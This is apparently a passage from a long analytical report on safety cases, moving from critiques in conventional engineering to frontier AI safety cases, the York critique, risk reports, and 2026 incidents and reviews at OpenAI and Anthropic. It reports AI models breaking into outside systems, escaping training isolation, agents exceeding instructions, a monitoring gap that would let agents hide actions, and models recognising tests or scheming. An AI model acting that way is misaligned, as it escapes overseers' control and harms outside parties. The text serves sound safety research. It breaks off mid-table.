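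| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice | Staff still disagree about who must deal with a hazard |
| They organise information more effectively | Reviewers take just as long to find the evidence they need |
| They address modern certification challenges | Assessors judge new kinds of system no more accurately |
| They offer an efficient path to certification | Certification takes more work than under a standard |
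| They are a practical, robust way to establish due diligence | Courts and regulators give them no weight after an accident |

Only the second claim is directly about finding more things that could go wrong. The last three are mainly about getting a system approved or defending the company afterwards, and an assurance case could do both without improving the design. So a practitioner who tells an interviewer that safety cases "work" may mean something quite different from what Leveson denies.

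In 2016, Sujan and colleagues compared how six UK industries used safety cases, to decide whether British healthcare should adopt them. They suggested that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to show regulators that the risks are acceptable. Like Rinehart and colleagues, they collected experience and did not measure accidents. They called for research on both the effectiveness and the cost of safety cases.

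### Fallacies in three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined the arguments in three real safety cases, chosen from eight that were publicly available. Two came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One concerned a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study of managing all of Europe's airspace as a single system. The third was for a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and had to cover at least the next ten million years.

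Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Pages examined | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole of European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many of the fallacies were simple. In the vertical spacing case, four statements were meant to support the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them said only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that it would work. The arguments that the whole airspace was safe had a more serious gap. They were based on the safety of its separate regions and didn't cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to the next.

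In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found ten fallacies, including only four of the eight that reviewer B found. If they searched independently and every fallacy was equally easy to find, A found about half of all the fallacies. The two pages would then contain about 20, including about six that neither reviewer noticed. The same calculation doesn't work for the vertical spacing case, because reviewer A stopped marking one recurring error while reviewer B marked it every time.

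This weakens the case for relying on a single expert reviewer. But a fallacy in an argument doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, and Greenwell and colleagues didn't assess the systems. They also chose arguments that people without specialist knowledge could follow. They expected to find fallacies in them, so they may have had confirmation bias themselves. They produced a checklist of 33 fallacies and planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether it helped reviewers.

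Both reviewers found the waste store's argument, which was in bulleted prose, the most convincing. The other two arguments used diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. A sample of three can't show that prose is better, but it raises the question of whether notation affects the quality of the thinking. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway wrote that a proper experiment on notations would be very difficult and that apparently nobody had done one. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs described an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of the argument. His QNX paper cites this work as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias.

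### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case's argument deserves. An analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway of NASA collected 12 such techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related statements. Six used theories that score belief and uncertainty separately, and one took a weighted average.

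Graydon and Holloway repeated the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to look for absurd results. They found such results for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to repeat and one had an unsuitable example.

In one test, Graydon and Holloway applied the technique to an argument covering 21 hazards, each with good evidence that the engineers had dealt with it. The technique rated the support for the top claim at 0.80 out of 1. They then changed the evidence for one hazard so that it pointed strongly towards danger. The rating fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the change. When they described 19 of the hazards as a single one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the rating fell to 0.08.

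Another technique included the analyst's confidence that the team had found all the hazards. Lowering this confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. This result is implausible, because someone who thought the hazard search was worthless would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

Inventors had published tests involving people for only two of the 12 techniques. In one, 31 master's students judged parts of arguments, and their judgements differed from the formula's results by about one step on a five-step scale. The students' answers differed from their own earlier ones by about as much, but the researchers had also used the students' answers to set up the formula. The other test measured how promising a technique sounded to 21 safety experts. After watching a presentation about it, 13 of them agreed that it would lead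 to more accurate assessments.

Graydon and Holloway were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often the techniques would mislead people in ordinary use, but they do show that a high score isn't a good enough reason for a manager to release a system. Practitioners seem to have reached a similar conclusion independently. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that they preferred to assess confidence in words rather than numbers.

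### Rival explanations and a feasible study

Habli and colleagues doubt that more studies of the same kind would do much to improve the poor evidence for safety cases. Most claims about safety cases are that using one correlates with some benefit. Habli and colleagues want researchers to explain step by step how the benefit comes about, so that each step can be checked. They would then compare rival explanations, including some unflattering to safety cases. Testing whether a safety case has any effect at all would be pointless, since it at least costs money and changes what engineers consider good practice.

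A good study might show when a theory holds. It might find, for example, that safety cases improve designs only if their writers expect a regulator to read them rigorously, or that the contradictions writers find change designers' minds only if the designers respect the writers.

Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that prescriptive guidelines call for. Researchers would interview and observe engineers to find out how well they understood the hazards, then count the safety events caused by the software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but a real difference for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They admit the study would be expensive and think close observation of individual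 projects is more practicable.

A smaller experiment could test the central disagreement without waiting for accidents. Researchers would give teams of three engineers the same early design for an insulin pump, with ten hazards planted in it. Five would lie within single components and five would arise from the way components interact. Each team would have two days to improve the design, using one of three methods:

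- Hazard analysis alone.
- A shorter hazard analysis and an ordinary safety case.
- A shorter hazard analysis and a safety case whose authors must also argue that the pump is unsafe.

Every team would have the same total time, so hours spent on the argument would leave less time for hazard analysis, as Leveson says happens in practice. Assessors who didn't know which method a team had used would count how many planted hazards its final design removed or controlled, and would give no credit for writing about a hazard.

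The rival explanations predict different results. If writing an argument exposes missing evidence, as Kelly and Hawkins believe, the teams with ordinary safety cases should fix more hazards than those with hazard analysis alone, especially hazards that arise between components. If Leveson is right, they should fix fewer. If what matters is asking how the system could fail, the teams that also argued that the system was unsafe should fix more hazards than those with ordinary safety cases.

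If teams fix five of the ten hazards on average, with a standard deviation of two, about 16 teams per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two hazards between any two methods. Testing three methods would therefore take 48 teams and 288 person-days, roughly three times the work Viger and colleagues put into their argument for the Large Hadron Collider.

Volunteers on a two-day exercise have no product launch or bonus at stake, so the experiment would show what each method can do when people want it to work. To test whether a demanding reader changes the result, the researchers could tell half the teams that an assessor might reject their design, but they would need more teams to measure the effect.

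## How AI researchers adopted safety cases and what safety engineers object to

In 2024, researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence began to write about safety cases, mainly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies that develop these models had started to publish policies for managing severe risks, but there was no agreed way for a company to show that a particular model was safe enough. In 2026, a group at the University of York complained that AI researchers had borrowed the safety case's name and reputation but left out much of what lets it influence a design.

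### Four arguments for deploying a model

An early and influential proposal came in March 2024 from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They had noticed that people were asking developers for evidence of safety without saying what would count. In their version, a safety case argues that a group of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during a set period of use. It can combine four kinds of argument:

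- Inability: the systems couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted them.
- Control: they might manage it if left alone, but measures such as monitoring prevent them.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause a catastrophe, but they reliably behave as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge them to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. For an inability argument, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) lists the ways in which a user or the AI could cause a catastrophe. The team turns these into test tasks, and the developer trains the model specifically to do them. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it couldn't do the real versions of those tasks either. The red team's list is the weak step because it is unlikely to cover everything,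 so the developer must argue that the team did about as well as real attackers would.

Trustworthiness is harder to establish. A model that behaved well in every test may meet a situation in use that no test covered, or it may be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got top marks on all three.

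They wrote for people deciding whether to deploy an AI system, either publicly or inside the company that made it. They added that their framework could be adapted for deciding whether to continue training.

### The British research programme

The British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced its own safety case programme in August 2024. According to the institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, existing models couldn't cause an irreversible loss of human control, so tests of their capabilities were enough to rule it out. Nobody could yet write a full safety case for a much more advanced model. The institute therefore planned to publish sketches, which were detailed guesses at the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. The sketches were meant to inform research decisions by showing which gaps people should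 work on before more dangerous models arrived.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) describes how a safety case could inform a company's board or a regulator. The developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and the board or regulator then decides. The paper's main example is again deployment. As an illustration, it defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer could not rule out that risk by running the system and counting disasters, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without one. The paper's sketch of a safety case instead argues that the system is unable to cause such an event.

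Two narrower pieces of work followed that autumn. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a collaboration with the institute and others, is about deciding whether a system is safe enough to develop and deploy. An AI system schemes when it hides its abilities and objectives while pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In November, the AI Security Institute presented a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The institute called the template a proof of concept and said a full safety case would also cover the company's safety culture and staff training.

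Hilton, Buhl and colleagues drew the institute's work together in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025). They wanted companies to use safety cases to decide whether a particular system meets the commitments in their safety policies. The paper is still influential, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it.

### The York objection

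*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews this literature from the point of view of safety engineering. Habli, who has defended safety cases against their critics, had already set out an approach to AI with other York researchers in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). That paper calls for the safety argument to cover the whole system.

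Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases usually start when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable danger, and argues that it is safe to release. In established practice, engineers work on the safety case from a system's design to its retirement, so the argument rests on the decisions they made to remove hazards or make them less likely.

They compare this with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made choices throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not because it didn't crash during tests. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but this is one step among many.

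Feakins and colleagues think the omission also undermines the reason for having AI safety cases. Clymer's and Buhl's groups both point out that nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases. But if AI researchers don't adopt those industries' methods, we can infer little about AI from the industries' record. The researchers should then describe their work as presenting evidence at deployment.

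The engine comparison is a good argument for careful development but a weaker one for safety cases, because regulators certify airliners without them. An AI company could match the care that goes into an engine by following detailed standards, if good ones existed. Feakins and colleagues say such standards don't yet exist for frontier AI, and their absence is a better reason to want an explicit safety argument.

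One of the stronger minor objections is that a published argument about cyberattacks cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports that claim. Kelly found the same gap in conventional safety cases, and it matters here because the claim is so broad.

They also object to Clymer's suggestion that evaluators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Haddon-Cave had proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, while Clymer and colleagues want to use both to put the AI system "on trial". Their proposal sounds more like what BlackBerry QNX did when it asked engineers to argue against its own product.

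### Two hazards, from training data to monitoring

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in the setting where people use it. The two example hazards are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and a model giving users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must show that it has sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

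A risk assessment comes before the argument. For weapons, it goes roughly like this:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data include relevant information. The data are too vast for the developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less common but doesn't eliminate them.
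3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.
4. The person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what is left.

The safety argument then combines these measures with others:

| Hazard | What the developer does | What it would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Filters the data before training | Fall in harmful answers compared with earlier models |
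| Help with weapons | Trains the model further on human feedback | Fall in harmful answers |
| Help with weapons | Gives the model rules in ordinary language | Hours of work before testers get around them |
| Help with weapons | Checks who users are, and limits who may retrain the model | Records of who has access |
| Help with weapons | Monitors the model's answers after release | Success rate of the monitoring |
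| Deceptive alignment | Trains the model to give a more faithful account of its reasoning | Increase in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Examines the model's inner workings for signs that it recognises tests | Share of examples with such signs |
| Deceptive alignment | Uses deliberative alignment and oversight by another model | Fall in the risk of deception |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitors the model's reasoning after release | Accuracy compared with human checkers |

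Unlike a developer making a simple inability argument, one following this plan would have to think about weapons before training, when it can still change the data, and write down why it left some material in. It would also need to ask what a new kind of model might make harder to control, and to do so before paying to train it rather than at release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of designs that perform better but reason in a form people can't read.

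The results in the right-hand column are all blank or "X%", which is reasonable in an illustration, but Feakins and colleagues don't say how large X has to be for a control to count as "sufficient". If an earlier model gave 1,000 harmful answers a day, a 90% reduction would still leave 100. In their example, the responsible person accepts the risk of a side effect of human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users. They don't say how that person should judge the more important remaining risk, that somebody still gets help with a weapon.

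They suggest the ALARP test for judging remaining risks in general, partly because an existential catastrophe appears to be infinitely severe, which makes even a tiny chance of one look unacceptable. But ALARP doesn't solve this problem, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is ever grossly disproportionate. A company would still need a limit on the probability itself, like the ones that Clymer's and Buhl's groups use as examples.

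### What developers can and can't specify

An engineer can choose an alloy with a known melting point and calculate whether a turbine blade will survive before anyone makes it. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method but has to train the model and test it to find out how it behaves. A defender of the AI researchers could say that this is why they rely on tests of finished models.

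Developers can make choices that affect a model's behaviour, though. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the selection of text about AI at this stage influenced how the finished model tended to behave. The paper's method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. A safety argument could therefore give a developer a reason to change the training data, and the change might not reduce performance much.

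But the researchers learned this by testing models, and almost every result in the York table would also come from tests. Filtering the data is a development decision, but only a test can show whether it worked. The contrast between arguing from development choices and arguing from tests is therefore less sharp for AI than for engines, and careful development is weak evidence of safety if nobody can predict what each choice will do.

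Deceptive alignment makes this worse because a deceptive model, unlike an engine, might behave well only when it recognises a test. This supports York's criticism of safety cases that rely on tests before release. It is also a problem for York's own argument, because a model that can pass the final tests by deception may also pass the tests of whether its training made it more honest in the same way.

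Three of York's claims hold for AI models as well as engines. Developers should look for hazards before training, because data is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. They can also specify and check the parts of the system outside the model, such as access controls and monitoring software, much as other engineers do. And they can choose a design partly because people can check it, as Bishop and Bloomfield recommended in 1998. For instance, a company might accept a slightly less capable model because people can read its reasoning.

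An AI system can't be judged safe to deploy for the same reason as an engine, because developers can't yet derive a model's behaviour from its design. A record of sensible decisions therefore can't replace tests, though testers can use it to decide what to look for.

### What the criticised authors say about development

The AI researchers did consider development, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. Buhl and colleagues say that managers could use a safety case to decide whether to start training a model, and that the development team could use it throughout the model's life to decide which safeguards to add. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues (2025), describes a team consulting a safety case, which the developer has been updating during the project, to decide whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing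 money from a bank. This is the kind of use the York researchers want, but the example is a few lines long and doesn't describe what the safety case would contain.

Another of the institute's papers, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, has more to do with training. It concerns a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help people supervise them. York cites it in its diagram as a possible control during development.

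Feakins and colleagues also object to Hilton's idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, because it splits up stages that affect one another. But nuclear operators also write a series of safety cases, starting before construction. If a company had to get a pretraining case accepted before it could begin training, it would face a hold point when the data is easiest to change. The risk, as with large nuclear safety cases, is that nobody checks whether the parts fit together.

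The focus on deployment is probably partly because the inability argument requires no particular design. The developer only has to show that the model fails the tests. Developers lose this option as models improve. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. Bowman's team had expected to make separate arguments from capability, alignment and control, but the argument from capability had become dubious because current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

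Anthropic finished the assessment months after it had released the model, so the work couldn't have influenced that release. It still exposed weaknesses that engineers could fix, including an untracked problem with file permissions that mattered in two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe the team studied. Bowman also recommends such assessments to other developers as a source of plans for future safeguards. A late assessment can still lead to better engineering, but an earlier one might have found the problem before Anthropic started using the model.

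### Should developers just gather evidence?

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI companies should put much effort into safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he says that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety would harm their thinking. He says the harm would be greater because a company would want its case to make it look good, and very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case. Leveson worries about the same confirmation bias in other industries.

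Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that nobody can rule out. Independent experts would see the confidential version and comment on what the company had removed from the public one. The report wouldn't need to conclude how large the risk is, which he considers an advantage because experts disagree so widely.

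Greenblatt takes seriously one objection to this, that companies should have to prove safety because evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse and they can avoid looking for more. If critics have to prove danger instead, sparse evidence looks like permission to continue rather than a reason to stop. He agrees, but expects that in practice companies would write bad safety cases and carry on. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where outsiders could criticise it, and wants companies to say when they can no longer make a convincing one.

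Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does much of this, because the people writing it collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think Greenblatt's actual target is paper safety, which safety engineers have complained about for years. They describe fairly what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will write under commercial pressure, and the Nimrod safety case shows that defining safety cases well doesn't prevent bad ones.

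A reader who commented on Greenblatt's article doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors much more willing to discuss extreme dangers. The military's short-lived "risk case" partly supports this doubt. At QNX, it helped to ask a different question of people who knew about the problems. An AI company could likewise ask its engineers how a model might cause harm, whatever it calls the resulting document. But neither a safety case nor a risk report will stop a release unless somebody has the power to refuse it.

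### Outside reviews in 2026

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The team included Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini or was only a piece of research.

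DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: the stealth of a top human expert and an understanding of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini didn't have both. The reviewers replied that a single bad change can cause severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, falls below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to cast doubt on DeepMind's assumption.

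The review supports York's view that developers should start by asking how a system could do harm. DeepMind had published no hazard analysis or list of safety requirements with its argument, so the reviewers had to work out for themselves how Gemini could do harm. They also pointed out that some of the abilities whose absence made Gemini safe are useful in a product. The developer is therefore working to add abilities that would invalidate its safety case.

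In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a provisional method for making understanding an explicit part of a safety decision in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They suggest that it may be useful to discover that people can't understand a highly advanced AI. A company that can't predict what a training method will do could then treat that as a reason for caution, even if the finished model passes its tests.

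They also looked at businesses that build products on frontier models. Such a business could use a safety case for the model as part of the argument that its own product is safe, much as a manufacturer can require a safety case from a subcontractor. However, AI developers don't currently supply safety cases to these businesses.

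## What AI companies and lawmakers did with safety arguments in 2025 and 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that AI developers should have to document the safety of their most capable models before continuing to train them. Most research on AI safety cases had dealt with the decision to release a finished model. OpenAI's proposal would require the safety argument earlier, while engineers can still change how the model learns. The company had paused its own training three days earlier after a series of incidents, and it started again three days later.

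In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety arguments, while the European Union and California began to require documents about severe risks from AI. A company could produce all of these documents without changing a model, so it matters which decision each one could have affected.

### A veto over training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training favours whatever scored well. Developers use it after pretraining to teach models to carry out long tasks by themselves. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects that making AI safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear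 power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The documentation should cover three subjects, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. The first is whether the tasks and graders could teach the model to misbehave, for instance by rewarding it for exploiting a flaw in a task. The second is how well the company isolates the model from other systems, and the third is how it monitors the model's behaviour. The company would then follow a procedure:

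1. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior managers review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
3. During training, the affected run pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent safety alert within a set time.
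4. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company pauses every run that the problem affects.

This is a hold point like those in older industries, and parts of it are well designed. An unanswered alert normally changes nothing, but here it stops the training run, so a manager who wants the run to continue has a reason to make sure somebody reads the alerts. The dissent report also makes it somebody's job to argue against the safety case.

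Individual vetoes also help. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and judge independently, at least one will notice it seven times out of eight, while a majority will notice it only half the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice because the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company. One of them, the head of research, may also be responsible for the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. That could make them care more about the argument or want it approved without trouble.

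The timing is a compromise. Before reinforcement learning, engineers can still change the tasks, graders, isolation and monitoring. But they have already finished pretraining, so they can no longer change the data choices that the York researchers care about most.

IT之家 and 卜 report that OpenAI was already putting its recommendations into practice in September 2026, though it expected to revise them. In November the company described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that statement, says training took place offline and staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

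| Practice | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the most capable models during reinforcement learning | Mandatory since August |
| Training without internet access | In force |
| Automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | In force |
| Safety documentation, dissent reports and vetoes | OpenAI said in September that it was introducing them |
| A framework to codify the practices | OpenAI was working on it in September |
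| Full safety cases | An aspiration |

Engineering controls are the practices most clearly in force. Practices that depend on a written argument are newer, and outsiders have less evidence of how they work.

### Incidents first, arguments second

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI also concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It began to rewrite the policy, most of which dated from 2023. It also paused its largest training run, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*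 (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources to safety.

The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. A company doesn't use that much more for the sake of appearances, but it was an incident that persuaded OpenAI to do so, and the guidelines on safety cases came more than a month later. A safety case might have helped in July, because somebody would have had to write down the claim that this model was too weak to need monitoring, and a dissenter could have asked for the evidence. But the company sincerely believed the claim, and the dissenter might have believed it too.

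On 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it announced a pause in training, its second in three months, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a separate incident that month, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

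The pause came before the guidelines, so the guidelines can't have caused it. The restart on 1 October is a better test of their influence. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training systems and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes escapes from isolated computers, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate.

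This is how a safety argument should work. People tried hard to disprove the claim that a model in training can't get out, succeeded, and changed the system before continuing. But a good security team could do all of this without writing an argument. Reuters reports the tests and the repairs before the restart, but doesn't mention a safety case, dissent report or vote by senior reviewers. The restart came three days after the guidelines, which doesn't prove that these were missing, because OpenAI may have been preparing them during the pause. OpenAI itself judged whether it was confident enough to restart, much as Aurora's managers judged their own trucks.

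Outsiders knew little about the decision at the time. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. Earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The company said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

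David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay about it on 3 October. He doubted that more rules would be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture, in which the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson is one former employee, but his job resembled that of the safety case writers Kelly described, who had to start from the design they were given.

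### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on whether its models might sabotage the people using them. The report covered models that customers were already using, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic followed it with a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a much longer one in August that covered the company's models up to 15 July.

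The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), considers three threats: misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend; AI that automates AI research; and help with chemical or biological weapons. Although Anthropic calls it a risk report, the part on misalignment has the structure of a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, including that:

- models are unlikely to have dangerous abilities that they conceal from testers;
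- the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely;
- if a model is misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe;
- the company has thought of the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

Four narrower claims support the third of these, drawing on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic judges that each claim alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are fairly independent.

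Several pieces of evidence that a model is aligned count for much more if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned. Four independent pieces reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If all four share one weakness and so count as a single piece, the chance is still 25%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that a model may recognise tests and behave better during them. Treating the evidence as independent without checking for shared weaknesses is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two control lanes without checking whether they share a power supply.

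The report also raises the rating of misalignment risk from February's "very low" to "low", though it says the evidence could still support the earlier rating. This is candid, but it is unclear whether the admission could have stopped anything.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, included this in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost it money, including delaying a model called Mythos. The delay is the kind of decision a safety argument should be able to change, but Mowshowitz's summary doesn't connect it with a risk report.

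Under the older policy, a failed argument was supposed to have a definite consequence. Now managers decide what to do about it. This gives the argument less power over development, although it may make its authors more honest. The company in the earlier relief valve example kept quiet because disclosure could delay its plant. An author can more easily write down a worse rating if they know it won't automatically stop a training run. Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, would accept less power over development in return for more honesty because he doubts that companies would stop anyway.

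### Agreement for different reasons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, which it covered in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but objected to the reasoning.

In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was particularly worried that the model recognised when people were testing it, and METR had noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

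Managers deciding whether to release Opus 4.6 couldn't have used those weeks as evidence. The lack of incidents was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In January 2026, an early version of the model had gained access to a real outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Because the incident happened in testing and not in public use, it doesn't contradict METR, but it shows that a company can have an incident in its records without knowing.

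Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

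Even when both sides agree that the risk is low, their reasons matter because models keep improving. In the following invented example, a company and a reviewer agree exactly on the overall risk from today's model. Each calculates it by multiplying three probabilities.

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
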